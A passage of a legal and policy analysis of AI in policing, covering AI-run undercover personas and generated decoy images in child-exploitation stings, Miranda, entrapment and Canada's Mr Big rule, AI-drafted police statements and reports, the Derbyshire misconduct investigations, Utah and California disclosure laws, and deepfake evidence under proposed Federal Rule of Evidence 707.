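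A model that is inconsistent about the character's age, or proposes a meeting before the target does, could ruin the prosecution. Undercover officers make the same mistakes, but each officer can make them in only a few conversations at a time. Commercial models usually refuse to play a child in a sexual conversation, which may be one reason officers still type these messages themselves.

### What police have bought and whom they have arrested

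Massive Blue's Overwatch is the best-documented attempt to automate the whole persona. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported in 2025, from public records, that American police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, the software scans open social media and other channels for possible suspects, then approaches them under a persona. Its personas include escorts, pimps, a 14-year-old boy and a college protester.

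Overwatch had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024, and none appear to have come to light since. A column in The Blaze noted that the company's co-founder declined to tell reporters which departments used it or whether it had led to arrests. Sales efforts have continued. In August 2026, KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* described a company offering AI personas to departments across the United States.

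The record is clearer for operations that used AI only to make pictures. In February 2024 a police officer in Snyder, Texas, created a profile for a 13-year-old girl, "Maddi". A man contacted it the same day, and the officer sent him an age-regressed photograph of herself. When he asked, she said Maddi was almost 14. He kept writing, remarked that men get locked up for talking to girls like her, and drove to a park to meet her. A jury convicted him of attempted enticement after deliberating for 30 minutes (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, *Jury Convicts Snyder Man of Attempted Enticement*, 2024).

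A police officer in Livonia, Michigan, put an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy, "Caleb", on a dating app without stating an age, according to *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026). A man messaged Caleb, learned within minutes that he was supposedly 15, and allegedly spent days arranging to meet him for sex. The officer identified the man by his phone number and by running his pictures through face recognition software, and police tracked his car to the meeting place. The man faces a federal charge of travelling with intent to engage in illicit sexual conduct, according to CBS News' *Chicago-area man arrested after attempting to meet up with 15-year-old*.

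| Operation | What was synthetic | Who wrote to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder, Texas, 2024 | Officer's age-regressed photograph | Officer | Conviction, 10-year sentence |
| Northern New York, 2025 | AI images of children | Federal agent | Guilty admission, 12-year sentence |
| Bloomfield, Connecticut | Officer made to look 14 | Officer | One man charged |
| Hartford, Connecticut | Three "age-reduced" pictures of a detective in an advert | Detective | Three men charged |
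| Livonia, Michigan, 2026 | AI-generated photograph | Officer | One man charged |
| Overwatch | The whole persona | Language model | No known arrests |

AI played a smaller part in the New York sentence than the table might suggest. *Federal court imposes 12-year sentence in child pornography case* (2026) reports that the man admitted sending abuse videos to an agent he believed was a 13-year-old. But he had also sent such material to other users, some of whom identified as children, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of New York, so investigators might well have caught him without a generated picture. The information about the AI images comes from Cole.

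### The case for letting police use them

The strongest argument for AI-generated pictures is that they replace pictures of real children. A Hartford police lieutenant said that sending offenders a real child's photograph would be unethical, according to The Advocate's *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026). Other investigative methods can be much worse than sending such a photograph. In 2015 the FBI took over a child abuse forum called Playpen and ran it for about two weeks to identify its users, who continued to share images of real children.

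Personas also keep officers away from dangerous people for longer. A detective who investigates traffickers from a desk risks less than one who meets them in a bar, although someone must still make the arrest. A program can answer messages at three in the morning, in Spanish. It can also maintain a character's online history for a year, which helps in networks whose members distrust newcomers.

Most of these benefits come from the pictures and from working online, and police can get both with an officer typing the messages. Automating the messages lets police reply faster, keep conversations going for longer and work in more languages. This might save a trafficking victim whom a small unit would have reached too late, but no published case shows that it has.

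### Undercover questions and *Miranda*

In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), a U.S. Supreme Court case, police placed an undercover agent in a cellblock with Lloyd Perkins, who was in jail on unrelated charges. The agent asked whether he had ever killed anybody, and Perkins described a murder. The Illinois courts suppressed his statements because he was in custody and answering a government agent's question without having received Miranda warnings.

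The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts, holding that police do not have to give Miranda warnings to a suspect who speaks voluntarily and does not know he is talking to an officer. The warnings are meant to counter the pressure people feel when they know police are questioning them, and the majority thought a man boasting to a cellmate does not feel it. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the police had still exploited the pressures of jail.

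The ruling easily covers AI personas, because their targets usually do not know they are talking to an official and are often at home. In the Livonia case, the officer could chat as Caleb for days without giving a warning. After his arrest, the target asked to see the officer at the jail and allegedly admitted everything. *Miranda* applied to that conversation if she questioned him, because by then he knew she was an officer.

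Police can also use *Perkins* to deliberately avoid giving Miranda warnings. Police Magazine's *Undercover Interrogation* advises officers who expect a suspect to invoke his rights to put an undercover agent in his cell instead of warning him. A jail that lets prisoners exchange messages on tablets could replace the agent with software, for far less than California police have paid agents to pose as prisoners.

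Due process still forbids threats and coercive promises. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Supreme Court found a prisoner's confession coerced because an informant posing as a gangster had offered to protect him from violent inmates in exchange for it. A confession obtained by an AI persona that made the same offer should also be treated as coerced.

A stricter rule applies once formal proceedings have begun, such as by indictment or a first appearance before a judge. In *Massiah v. United States* (1964), a man indicted on drug charges talked in a car with his co-defendant, who had secretly let agents install a radio transmitter. The Court barred the prosecution from using his statements because agents had deliberately drawn them out without his lawyer present. In *United States v. Henry* (1980), the Court applied the rule to a paid informant in the defendant's jail. The FBI had told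 the informant not to ask about the robbery, but the Court held that the government had created a situation likely to make Henry talk.

The Court later allowed testimony from an informant who had only listened. Police would struggle to describe a chatbot as only listening, because it replies to every message and so keeps the conversation going.

The Sixth Amendment right to counsel covers only the crime already charged. Suppose prosecutors have charged a man with robbery, and a police persona called "Heidi" befriends him online. Police may not use her to get him talking about that robbery, but they may use her to ask about an uncharged one. Software that contacts people automatically would therefore need a current list of who has been charged with what, and few police databases are that reliable.

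### Entrapment

Entrapment is a defence to the crime itself. In federal courts, a defendant must first point to evidence that the government induced him to commit the offence, and merely offering an opportunity does not count as inducement. Prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed to commit it.

The leading case, *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), involved fake personas like those an AI agent could adopt, but government agents ran them by mail. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought two magazines with photographs of nude boys when that was legal. Over the next 26 months, agents wrote to him in the name of five invented organisations and a fake pen pal, asking about his tastes and denouncing censorship. He eventually ordered an illegal magazine, and a search of his house found no other illegal material of his own. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction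 by five votes to four because prosecutors had not proved that he was predisposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him.

None of the men in the recent stings seems to have a defence that strong. They made the first contact or answered an advert, and police say they carried on after learning the supposed child's age. Mike Lawlor, a former prosecutor, told The Advocate that these operations are like an officer posing as a drug dealer on a street corner and waiting for customers. Felipe Rodriguez, a retired New York detective, warned that a defence lawyer could point out that the picture isn't real. But all undercover work involves deception, and a false picture does not by itself push anyone into a crime.

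An AI-generated picture matters more if it gives a misleading impression of the persona's age. A generator can produce a "15-year-old" who looks 22, and a defendant might say he thought the stated age was a joke or role play. Police should keep every picture they sent, and the instructions used to generate it, so that a jury can judge that claim.

In California and some other states, entrapment depends on whether the police behaved in a way likely to make a normally law-abiding person offend. Judges have had to guess whether they did. If software sent the same offer to 5,000 people, its log would show how many accepted, and a high rate would be good evidence that the offer tempted people with no criminal plans. Defence lawyers can make that argument only if they see the whole log.

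### Canada's rule for "Mr Big" confessions

The entrapment defence does not help a suspect whom an AI persona persuades to confess to an old crime, because the police did not induce that crime. Canada has the best-developed rule for this problem. In a "Mr Big" operation, undercover officers recruit a suspect into an invented criminal gang, pay and befriend him, and then introduce him to its boss, who asks about his past crimes. Canadian police had used the technique more than 350 times by 2008.

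*R v Hart* (2014) began with the drowning of Nelson Hart's three-year-old twin daughters in Newfoundland in 2002. Hart was poor and had almost no friends. Over four months, undercover officers staged 63 scenarios, flew him around the country and paid him more than $15,000. When Mr Big questioned him, Hart first said he'd had a seizure. Mr Big told him not to lie, and Hart then said he had killed the girls.

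Canada's ordinary voluntariness rule did not apply, since it covers only statements to someone the suspect believes is in authority. The Supreme Court of Canada therefore made a new rule that presumes confessions to undercover officers posing as gang members inadmissible. Prosecutors must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the confession's value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect, including the risk that jurors will convict a man because he was eager to join a gang. A court judges that value by examining the length of the operation, the rewards and threats, and the suspect's personality, and then looking for confirmation, such as a detail that police had not made public. A court can also exclude a confession if police abused their position, for example by preying on mental illness or addiction. The Supreme Court excluded Hart's confession, and prosecutors dropped the case.

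The *Hart* test would suit AI personas because a full log would let a judge count the messages and promises, and check whether the suspect or the software first mentioned a detail that supposedly only the culprit knew. But the rule as framed covers only invented criminal organisations. If an AI persona spends five months becoming a suspect's only friend and then says she cannot love a man who keeps secrets from her, the rule would not apply, though she puts the same kind of pressure on him to confess. A legislature that adopts the *Hart* rule should extend it to any confession that police obtain through a sustained false relationship.

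### Germany's rule for computer-generated abuse images

Some abuse forums admit new members only after they upload abuse images, because the operators know that police may not normally do so. In 2020 the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, created an exception for criminal investigations, in what is now section 184b(6) of the criminal code. Officers may share an image if it does not depict a real event and was made without using a picture of a child or young person. Solving the case by other means must also be impossible or much more difficult.

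Section 110d of the Code of Criminal Procedure also requires a court's consent. The application must explain that the officers have been thoroughly prepared, and the court consents in writing and for a limited time. In an emergency a prosecutor can consent instead, but officers must stop if the court does not agree within three working days. It is unclear how often police have used the power.

The condition about pictures of children has become harder to apply since 2020. Modern image generators are trained on enormous collections of photographs, some of which show children. If training a generator on those photographs counts as using them, few current tools would qualify. A narrower reading, which would only bar police from altering a particular child's picture, would keep the power usable but give less protection to children whose photographs were used in training. Police also cannot take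 back what they upload, so offenders can keep the images and pass them on.

German law fits automated conversation less well. A worksheet by Heinrich and Reinbacher (2025), two German criminal law professors, lists three kinds of covert investigator: police officers who work under a lasting false identity, officers who briefly play a role such as a drug buyer, and private informants. Software is none of these, though the officer who runs it might belong to one of the first two groups. An officer with a lasting false identity needs a prosecutor's consent, and also a court's if the operation targets a particular suspect. The law does not settle whether an officer running 500 personas needs one approval or 500. Britain's rules on covert sources also apply to "a person" who forms a relationship for a covert purpose.

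### What changes with scale

The number of officers has always limited undercover work. Police in Stamford, Connecticut, made 27 arrests in undercover operations between January and mid-November 2026, according to News 12 Connecticut's *Stamford police announce 27 arrests in undercover online predator investigations* (2026). In September, the California Attorney General's Office's *Combating Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026) announced a nine-day operation in San Diego County that combined undercover agents with checks on parolees. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Operation Chatter Box* (2026) reported that the operation led to 15 arrests, 12 of them for allegedly seeking to meet minors. Departments with few officers have to choose their targets, which has protected everyone else without legislation.

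Contact with large numbers of people does not by itself make an operation unfair. In 2013 the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes used an animated ten-year-old girl, "Sweetie", in online chat rooms. Some 20,000 people contacted her in about ten weeks, and the charity identified 1,000 adults who had offered money for sexual acts on a webcam. The handful of staff who operated her waited for people to approach.

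When an AI persona sends offers to people who have shown no interest in a crime, most of those who accept may not have been looking to commit one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program messages 10,000 people to offer them a stolen phone, and that 50 of them already buy stolen goods. If 40 of those 50 accept, and so do 1 percent of everyone else, the program gets about 140 acceptances, roughly 100 of them from people who were not looking for stolen goods. If officers instead approach 100 people, half of whom are buyers, the same rates yield 40 acceptances from buyers and probably none or one from anyone else.

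*Jacobson* would give many of those 100 people a good defence, but they could use it only at trial, and most American defendants plead guilty. AI personas also make repeated contact possible with almost no effort. Two federal agencies spent more than two years sending mail to Jacobson, while software could write to thousands of people every week and test which wording gets a reply.

Investigators may use a persona without looking for a crime. Overwatch's "college protester" gathers intelligence on people because of their politics, and 404 Media pointed out that the Trump administration had recently revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had joined protests. A student who loses a visa because of something said to a persona may never face a criminal trial, so the entrapment defence and the rules on excluding evidence would not protect them.

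### Rules that would fit

Software should not approach anyone unless police have reasonable grounds to suspect that person. Canada already requires reasonable suspicion before officers offer someone a chance to commit a crime, although police may suspect a place instead of a person. In *R v Ramelson* (2022), police posted fake escort adverts, and after a man agreed to a deal, an officer revealed that the "escort" was underage. The Supreme Court of Canada found no entrapment because police had reasonable suspicion about a narrowly defined part of the website. But it warned that online operations can reach far more people than street operations, so police must define the space carefully.

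Under that rule, police could run a passive decoy such as Sweetie in a chat room known for abuse, but they could no longer message strangers in the hope of finding an offender. That practice is the part of Overwatch that most needs a justification and has the least evidence to support it. For protest groups, the threshold should be suspicion of a specific crime, since a political opinion is not evidence of one.

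The German procedure for generated images is a good model for authorising whole personas, because someone outside the investigating unit approves the operation for a limited time. The approval should also state how many people the software may contact. Otherwise a judge could approve thousands of conversations with a single form.

Software running an undercover persona should stop messaging a target after a refusal or a small number of unanswered messages, and it should never be the first to propose a crime. Under *Jacobson*, officers have to guess how much persistence is too much, but software has to be programmed with a number, even though any exact number would be arbitrary. A limit would hinder some legitimate investigations, since a cautious trafficker may ignore several messages before he answers, but an officer could then take over by hand.

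Police should keep records of AI personas as complete as those for AI interviewers. The defence should receive the defendant's own conversation and the anonymised overall results, including how many people the persona approached and how many refused. American prosecutors must already disclose evidence that favours the defendant, but a department that bought a secret product may not have these figures or may have promised the supplier not to release them. Contracts should require suppliers to provide the figures and allow their disclosure. Some departments would probably drop cases to protect a persona still in use, as they now do to protect informants.

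People whom police never charge need a separate rule. Germany generally requires the authorities to notify the targets of undercover investigators once this no longer endangers the investigation or anyone's safety. AI personas could require thousands of these notices, which would be a useful deterrent. Publishing totals would be cheaper. American courts report each year how many wiretaps there were and how many intercepted conversations were incriminating, and police could publish the same figures for personas.

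## AI in police statements, transcripts and reports

Spoken words pass through several steps before they reach a case file, whereas chats between an undercover AI persona and its target are logged exactly as typed. Police record an interview or call, software transcribes it, a language model drafts a statement or report from the transcript, and an officer signs it. Prosecutors then read the result, often without playing the recording. Police forces have adopted these tools faster than any software that questions suspects, and some of the tools' mistakes have already influenced official decisions.

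### How an account changes on its way to court

Suppose the partner in the robbery case tells detectives, "I didn't go in. I was, like, outside, and he come out running, so I ran." The transcription software misses a syllable and prints "I did go in." A language model then summarises the transcript as "The suspect admitted entering the store, acted as a lookout and fled the scene." The suspect never mentioned being a lookout. "Fled" makes running sound guilty, and the summary leaves out that the other man ran first.

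| Step | Typical error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Starts late, or misses gestures | The people in the room |
| Automatic transcript | Drops a "not", confuses speakers or invents a phrase | Anyone who plays the recording |
| AI-drafted statement or report | Omits, adds or rewords a detail | The speaker and the officer |
| Officer's signature | Approves a draft the officer only skimmed | A supervisor or prosecutor who compares it with the recording |
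| Court file | Repeats the error in summaries | A defence lawyer who has the recording and the first draft |

Errors become harder to notice at each step, because a prosecutor who reads "acted as a lookout" cannot tell that the phrase came from software. If the statement, the risk assessment and the case summary are all based on one transcript, a single mistake can also appear in three documents that seem to corroborate each other.

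According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), software used for a police report in Utah picked up the soundtrack of Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Someone corrected the report before the officer submitted it. Anyone could catch that error, but if the background audio had come from a crime drama, the invented sentence might have fitted the case and been harder to notice.

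### Errors in transcription

Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large American companies on interviews with Black and white speakers. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Current systems are much better, but a police department still needs to know whether its system works equally well for everyone it interviews.

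An average also doesn't show which words are wrong. Omitting "not" from the partner's sentence would count as one error, the same as omitting "like", even though only the first would reverse the meaning.

Newer systems can also produce fluent sentences that nobody said. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of the audio segments they tested, and that 38 percent of these inventions contained something harmful, such as violence. If the same rate applied to an hour's interview cut into 360 ten-second segments, the transcript would contain three or four inventions. The real number could be lower with a current model or higher with a poor recording. The study also found more inventions in transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder, who tend to pause for longer, and frightened witnesses may pause a lot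 too.

AI transcription tools need to be tested specifically on police interviews, because people in them mumble, cry and talk over each other. Norway's AI4Interviews project has tested AI tools on such interviews. In Britain, the government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists transcribing witness statements among "time-consuming back-office tasks", along with form-filling. That description understates the risk, because a transcript determines what most later readers think the witness said.

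### The Hertfordshire pilot

Police in Hertfordshire, north of London, tried a tool called ADA in domestic abuse cases. Victims whose cases are not urgent can speak to an officer by video instead of waiting for a visit. After the call, ADA transcribes the audio and drafts a witness statement, a risk assessment and a summary for the next officer. The draft statement takes two or three minutes. The officer checks it and agrees a final version with the victim, who signs it electronically.

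*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) assessed the first version of ADA for the Open University by interviewing users and analysing its drafts. The drafts had few spelling or grammar mistakes once the early faults had been fixed, but they explained the incidents poorly. They contained small omissions and errors, including some invented details. Their style was mainly academic, with words that witnesses don't normally use. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* adds that the drafts were less readable than the average statement written by an officer.

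An English witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, as if she were speaking in court. If an offender swore at her, the statement should repeat the swearing, but most transcription tools remove it. In a case about threats, the exact words may be the main evidence. A polished statement can also cause trouble for a truthful victim at trial if a defence lawyer asks her what a word in it means and she doesn't know.

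Victims may not reliably catch errors in these drafts. A victim reads her draft soon after describing the abuse, and it comes from the police. If she accepts an invented detail while reading, she may later remember it, as people did in the experiments on misleading questions, and her evidence in court will then repeat the error.

ADA shows some of the material it relied on, including the "points to prove" for an offence, so an officer can trace a sentence back to its source more quickly. The same feature could encourage drafts that fit the legal definition of a crime better than the victim's account did. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird do not report in their summary whether this happened.

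The pilot's results on time savings were mixed. ADA helped officers who found writing difficult, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it, and extra quality checks offset some of the time saved. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that the concept was still unproven. Hertfordshire had a second version ready for trials by the time they finished, so their findings may not apply to the current tool.

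The best controlled test of report-writing software found no significant difference in how long officers took to write a report. It tested Draft One, made by the American company Axon, which turns body-camera audio into a draft report and prompts the officer to check it and fill gaps. Ian Adams and colleagues randomly assigned the tool within the patrol division of one American police department, covering 85 officers and 755 reports. The trial used a 2024 product and did not measure whether the reports were more accurate. The result still matters to police because saving time is the main reason they give for buying such tools.

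### The Derbyshire investigation

Sky News' *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026) reported on 13 June 2026 that an officer in Derbyshire, in central England, was under investigation on suspicion of perverting the course of justice, over the alleged use of AI to create evidence in "a number of cases". The force took the officer off frontline duties and said it had made no arrests. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the case was believed to be the first of its kind in British criminal justice.

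Unnamed sources later alleged, in accounts summarised in Irish Legal News' *England*, that the officer, a detective, had used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and the case summaries that police send to prosecutors. He had allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to reach results he thought were justified. He had worked on several rape investigations, and the authorities are reviewing some rape convictions.

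The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, has contacted defence lawyers and courts but has not disclosed how many convictions are affected. In June, Alex Murray, the interim director of PoliceAI, said he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because police misused AI. In late August the investigation was still under way and had not led to charges.

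If the allegations are true, the harm depends on which document the chatbot wrote. A slanted case summary could persuade a prosecutor to charge someone whom an accurate summary would have cleared, though jurors would normally hear the witnesses rather than read the summary. An exaggerated impact statement could lengthen a sentence. It could also undermine a truthful complainant's credibility if a defence lawyer spots the exaggeration and asks what else she has exaggerated. Reviewers therefore have to check what the chatbot changed in each case and who relied on it.

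Testing the software's accuracy would not have prevented this, because the chatbot allegedly did what the detective asked. The instructions he typed would be the most useful evidence, because a force that keeps only the finished document cannot tell whether an officer asked for a faithful summary or a persuasive one.

A further investigation in Derbyshire became public in October. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police, is examining whether a senior detective used Microsoft's Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. TechSpot, drawing on the BBC, reported that the detective allegedly used it to formulate policy, assess risk and justify decisions, and entered sensitive case details. The force referred the matter to the IOPC on 23 June after an internal review. The detective has received a notice of alleged gross misconduct,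 and the IOPC has made no finding.

Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, an anonymous summary, says the detective is a different officer from the one accused in June. It explains that senior investigators write down the reasons for their decisions as a case develops, and that defence lawyers can search these notes for flaws. If a chatbot composed the reasons, the notes would no longer show what the investigator was thinking, however sensible they sounded.

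Derbyshire had already approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal information. That condition is hard to reconcile with the permission, since most useful police reports contain some of that information. The IOPC is investigating the thirteen months after the approval, so if its suspicions are correct, officers' compliance went unchecked for up to a year.

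### The pause on court statements

Shortly before the Derbyshire case became public, Murray told several forces to stop using commercial AI tools to help write court statements. The tools had not been fully assessed. "We need to slow it down a bit," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which relied on the Financial Times. He wanted such tools to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt".

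No one has said what that would mean in numbers. A tool might get 99 percent of sentences right and still put one false sentence in every two-page statement. The phrase also describes how sure jurors must be after hearing all the evidence, so it does not translate directly into an error rate for one document.

Murray added that every force had a policy telling officers to check everything Copilot produces. Such checking can fail, as it did at West Midlands Police. Copilot invented a match between the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United, and the force cited it in the advice that led a local safety group to bar Maccabi's fans from a game against Aston Villa in November 2025. The chief constable apologised, and the affair contributed to his early retirement in January 2026. Anyone could have caught that error in a minute by checking a fixture list, but checking a quotation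 from a private conversation requires listening to the conversation itself.

The pause may not be binding. Some reports describe it as an order and others as a request, and under *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* each chief officer decides how their force uses AI. PoliceAI tests tools and gives advice, but it does not make operational decisions or ethical judgements about whether to use them.

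PoliceAI has slowed the use of this software but is also promoting it. Its first-year priorities include "case file assistants" and trials of transcription and translation tools. Police Professional reported that trials of tools to prepare and check case files would begin in 2026, with a national rollout planned for 2027. The two positions are compatible if the trials come first and poor results can stop the rollout. Publishing a threshold, such as the number of invented facts per hundred statements that would stop it, would make that credible. The government has promised a public register of police AI tools and their risks, which would be a natural place to publish the results.

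### Software that searches recordings for admissions

Police in Oklahoma City used software called Longeye to search recordings of prisoners' phone calls, and a translated call yielded a confession. Detectives have always been able to listen to jail calls but seldom have time to play them all. Software can transcribe and translate thousands of hours of calls and flag passages that sound like admissions.

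The main danger in using software to translate recorded jail calls is that police will misunderstand what the prisoner said. *Miranda* does not apply when a prisoner talks to his sister, because he is not answering police questions. Nobody has coerced him, and callers usually hear a message that the jail is recording them. But a translation can change the meaning of his words. In Spanish, "me echaron el muerto" means roughly "they pinned it on me", but a literal translation is "they threw the dead man on me". A detective who reads the literal version in a murder case could mistake a claim of innocence for a description of the body. Before police rely on a translated admission, a human interpreter should translate the original audio without first seeing the software's version.

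False alarms also matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 10,000 calls contain a real admission, and that the software finds all five but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Detectives then have about 105 calls to check, of which about 100 contain no admission. The software works very well if they listen to all 105, but badly if they treat a flag as a reason to suspect the caller.

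A police department that searches calls for admissions should also search them for denials and alibis, and give the defence both lists. If a man tells his mother on ten calls that he was at work during the robbery, and on an eleventh says "I messed up", he has not clearly confessed, but a search for admissions returns only the eleventh call. Searching for denials and alibis would also help American prosecutors meet their duty to disclose favourable evidence held by the police.

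### Keeping the first version

The 2026 English civil case *Godwin v Godwin* shows why the earliest record of an account matters when AI has been used. The defendant and his former wife said they had written their own statements and used ChatGPT only to correct spelling, grammar and presentation, but they no longer had the original drafts. The judge could not be sure that the words were theirs and treated the evidence cautiously, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*.

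The other decision, *R v FGD*, concerned the rape trial that stopped because the complainant had prepared with AI. A search of the complainant's phone had found mock cross-examination questions with suggested answers. According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026), the Court of Appeal agreed that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing this way, but reversed the trial judge's ruling and ordered a new trial. The complainant had given the main account in a recorded police interview long before using AI, so jurors could compare that recording with the later answers.

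The court suggested that police chiefs, the CPS and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI. In the civil courts, the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, went further and consulted on requiring a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content of a trial statement. Rephrasing the witness's evidence would count as generating content. ADA rephrases evidence by design, so a statement it drafted could not carry that declaration. At the end of June the council was still deciding whether existing rules were enough. Its proposal exempted transcription, although an inaccurate transcript can change the evidence more than rephrasing does.

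### What Utah and California require

Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, was one of the first American laws on AI-written police reports. Each police department that uses generative AI must have a policy on it. A report written wholly or partly by generative AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, adds duties that let someone else check the officer's work.

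| Duty | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Department policy | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that AI helped write the report | Yes | Yes |
| Officer vouches for the contents | Yes, by certification | Yes, by signature |
| First AI draft kept | No | Yes, as long as the final report |
| Audit trail | No | Yes, naming the user and any footage used |

A notice alerts a defence lawyer to a possible problem, and the first draft shows where to look. If the word "lookout" appears in both the draft and the final report, the lawyer can ask the officer whether it came from the suspect or the software. If the officer deleted the word, that is some evidence that he read the draft carefully.

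Without such a law, a department may have no draft to hand over. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to store the original draft. An Axon product manager had said the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". California's rule makes that design unlawful for police in the state.

The California law has gaps. It concerns reports, so it may not cover an officer who writes his own report from a faulty AI transcript. It also does not require the department to keep the officer's instructions to the software, which would be the crucial evidence in a case like Derbyshire's. If an officer told the software to slant a report, the first draft would already be slanted, and without the instructions an investigator could not tell whether the officer or the model was responsible.

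### A duty without exclusion

In 2026, Utah legislators considered another bill, SB 205, which passed the Senate but appears to have failed after that. Under one clause, a breach of the bill's requirements would not have barred the use of the material in court. The two existing laws have no such clause, but neither requires a judge to exclude a report because the officer left out the notice.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. A missing disclaimer does not make a report false, and excluding accurate evidence over a formality could free a guilty person. Exclusion would also have a limited effect, because American rules of evidence generally keep police reports out of the prosecution's case against a defendant anyway, and the officer testifies instead. Reports have more influence earlier, when prosecutors decide on charges, judges set bail and defendants consider a plea, usually before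 anyone has ruled on the evidence.

A duty to disclose AI use can help even if breaching it has no consequence in court. Supervisors can discipline officers who breach it, lawyers can question officers about it under oath, and researchers can count how many reports AI wrote. But these benefits depend on someone discovering the breach. An officer who leaves out the notice also removes the reader's main reason to suspect that AI was involved, so officers who ignore the rule completely are the least likely to be caught. The audit trail can expose them only if someone compares it with the reports.

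Prosecutors can impose a consequence themselves by refusing reports. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI, after seeing a draft that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. That rule is blunt, but it applies before charging. Under a milder version, a prosecutor could return any AI-assisted report until the police supply the notice, the first draft and the recording.

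A legislature could also provide that, if police failed to keep the first draft, the prosecution could not rely on the report's version of what a suspect said unless a recording confirmed it. Playing the tape would then rule out the partner's supposed admission that he entered the store. The officer could still testify from memory, although he might have refreshed it by reading the software's draft.

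## Machine-made evidence at trial

Jurors seldom read police reports, but they do watch recordings, and AI can now make or alter a recording, or draw a conclusion from one. Before the jury sees such evidence, a judge may have to decide whether it is authentic, meaning that it is what the lawyer offering it claims it is, and whether it is reliable, meaning that the method behind it gives correct results. If a face recognition program names the wrong man, a printout of its answer is authentic but misleading.

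### How a good fake reaches the jury

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs authentication in federal courts, and many states have copied it. The lawyer offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, but the judge need not be convinced that it is. A shop assistant's testimony that a video shows her shop and a man she recognises is usually enough, and the jury decides whether she is right.

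The test for reliability is stricter. Before a jury can hear an expert's opinion, Rule 702 requires the lawyer calling the expert to persuade the judge that the opinion will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied properly.

The low threshold for authentication did little harm when a convincing fake video took skill and money to make. A deepfake copies a real person's face, so a witness may honestly recognise him in a video of something that never happened. Daniel Capra, a law professor, raised this problem with the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). He drafts changes to the federal rules for the committee, which is made up of judges and lawyers. According to Capra, a federal court in Virginia accepted a video on a witness's word despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. Jurors are a weak second check, since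 people did no better than chance on the best fakes in SLED-1400.

In a federal case in Texas, a grand jury indicted someone because of false audiovisual material that a confidential informant had given the government. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) found no ruling on authenticity in the dismissed case and no sign that a forensic examination had detected the fabrication. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

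### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 was written for human experts. If a prosecutor calls a police technician as an ordinary witness to present a facial recognition match, and the technician does not know how the program works, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to the match. The committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended a new Rule 707 for public comment to close this gap. The first version applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if a human witness would have needed to be an expert to give the same evidence. It made an exception for "simple scientific instruments".

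By February 2026 the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Supporters said courts already face the problem. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that lawyers were offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal defender, distinguished between copying a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and feeding them to an AI tool that infers who the owner's main contacts are. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge can currently admit such an inference through a lay witness without Rule 702 review.

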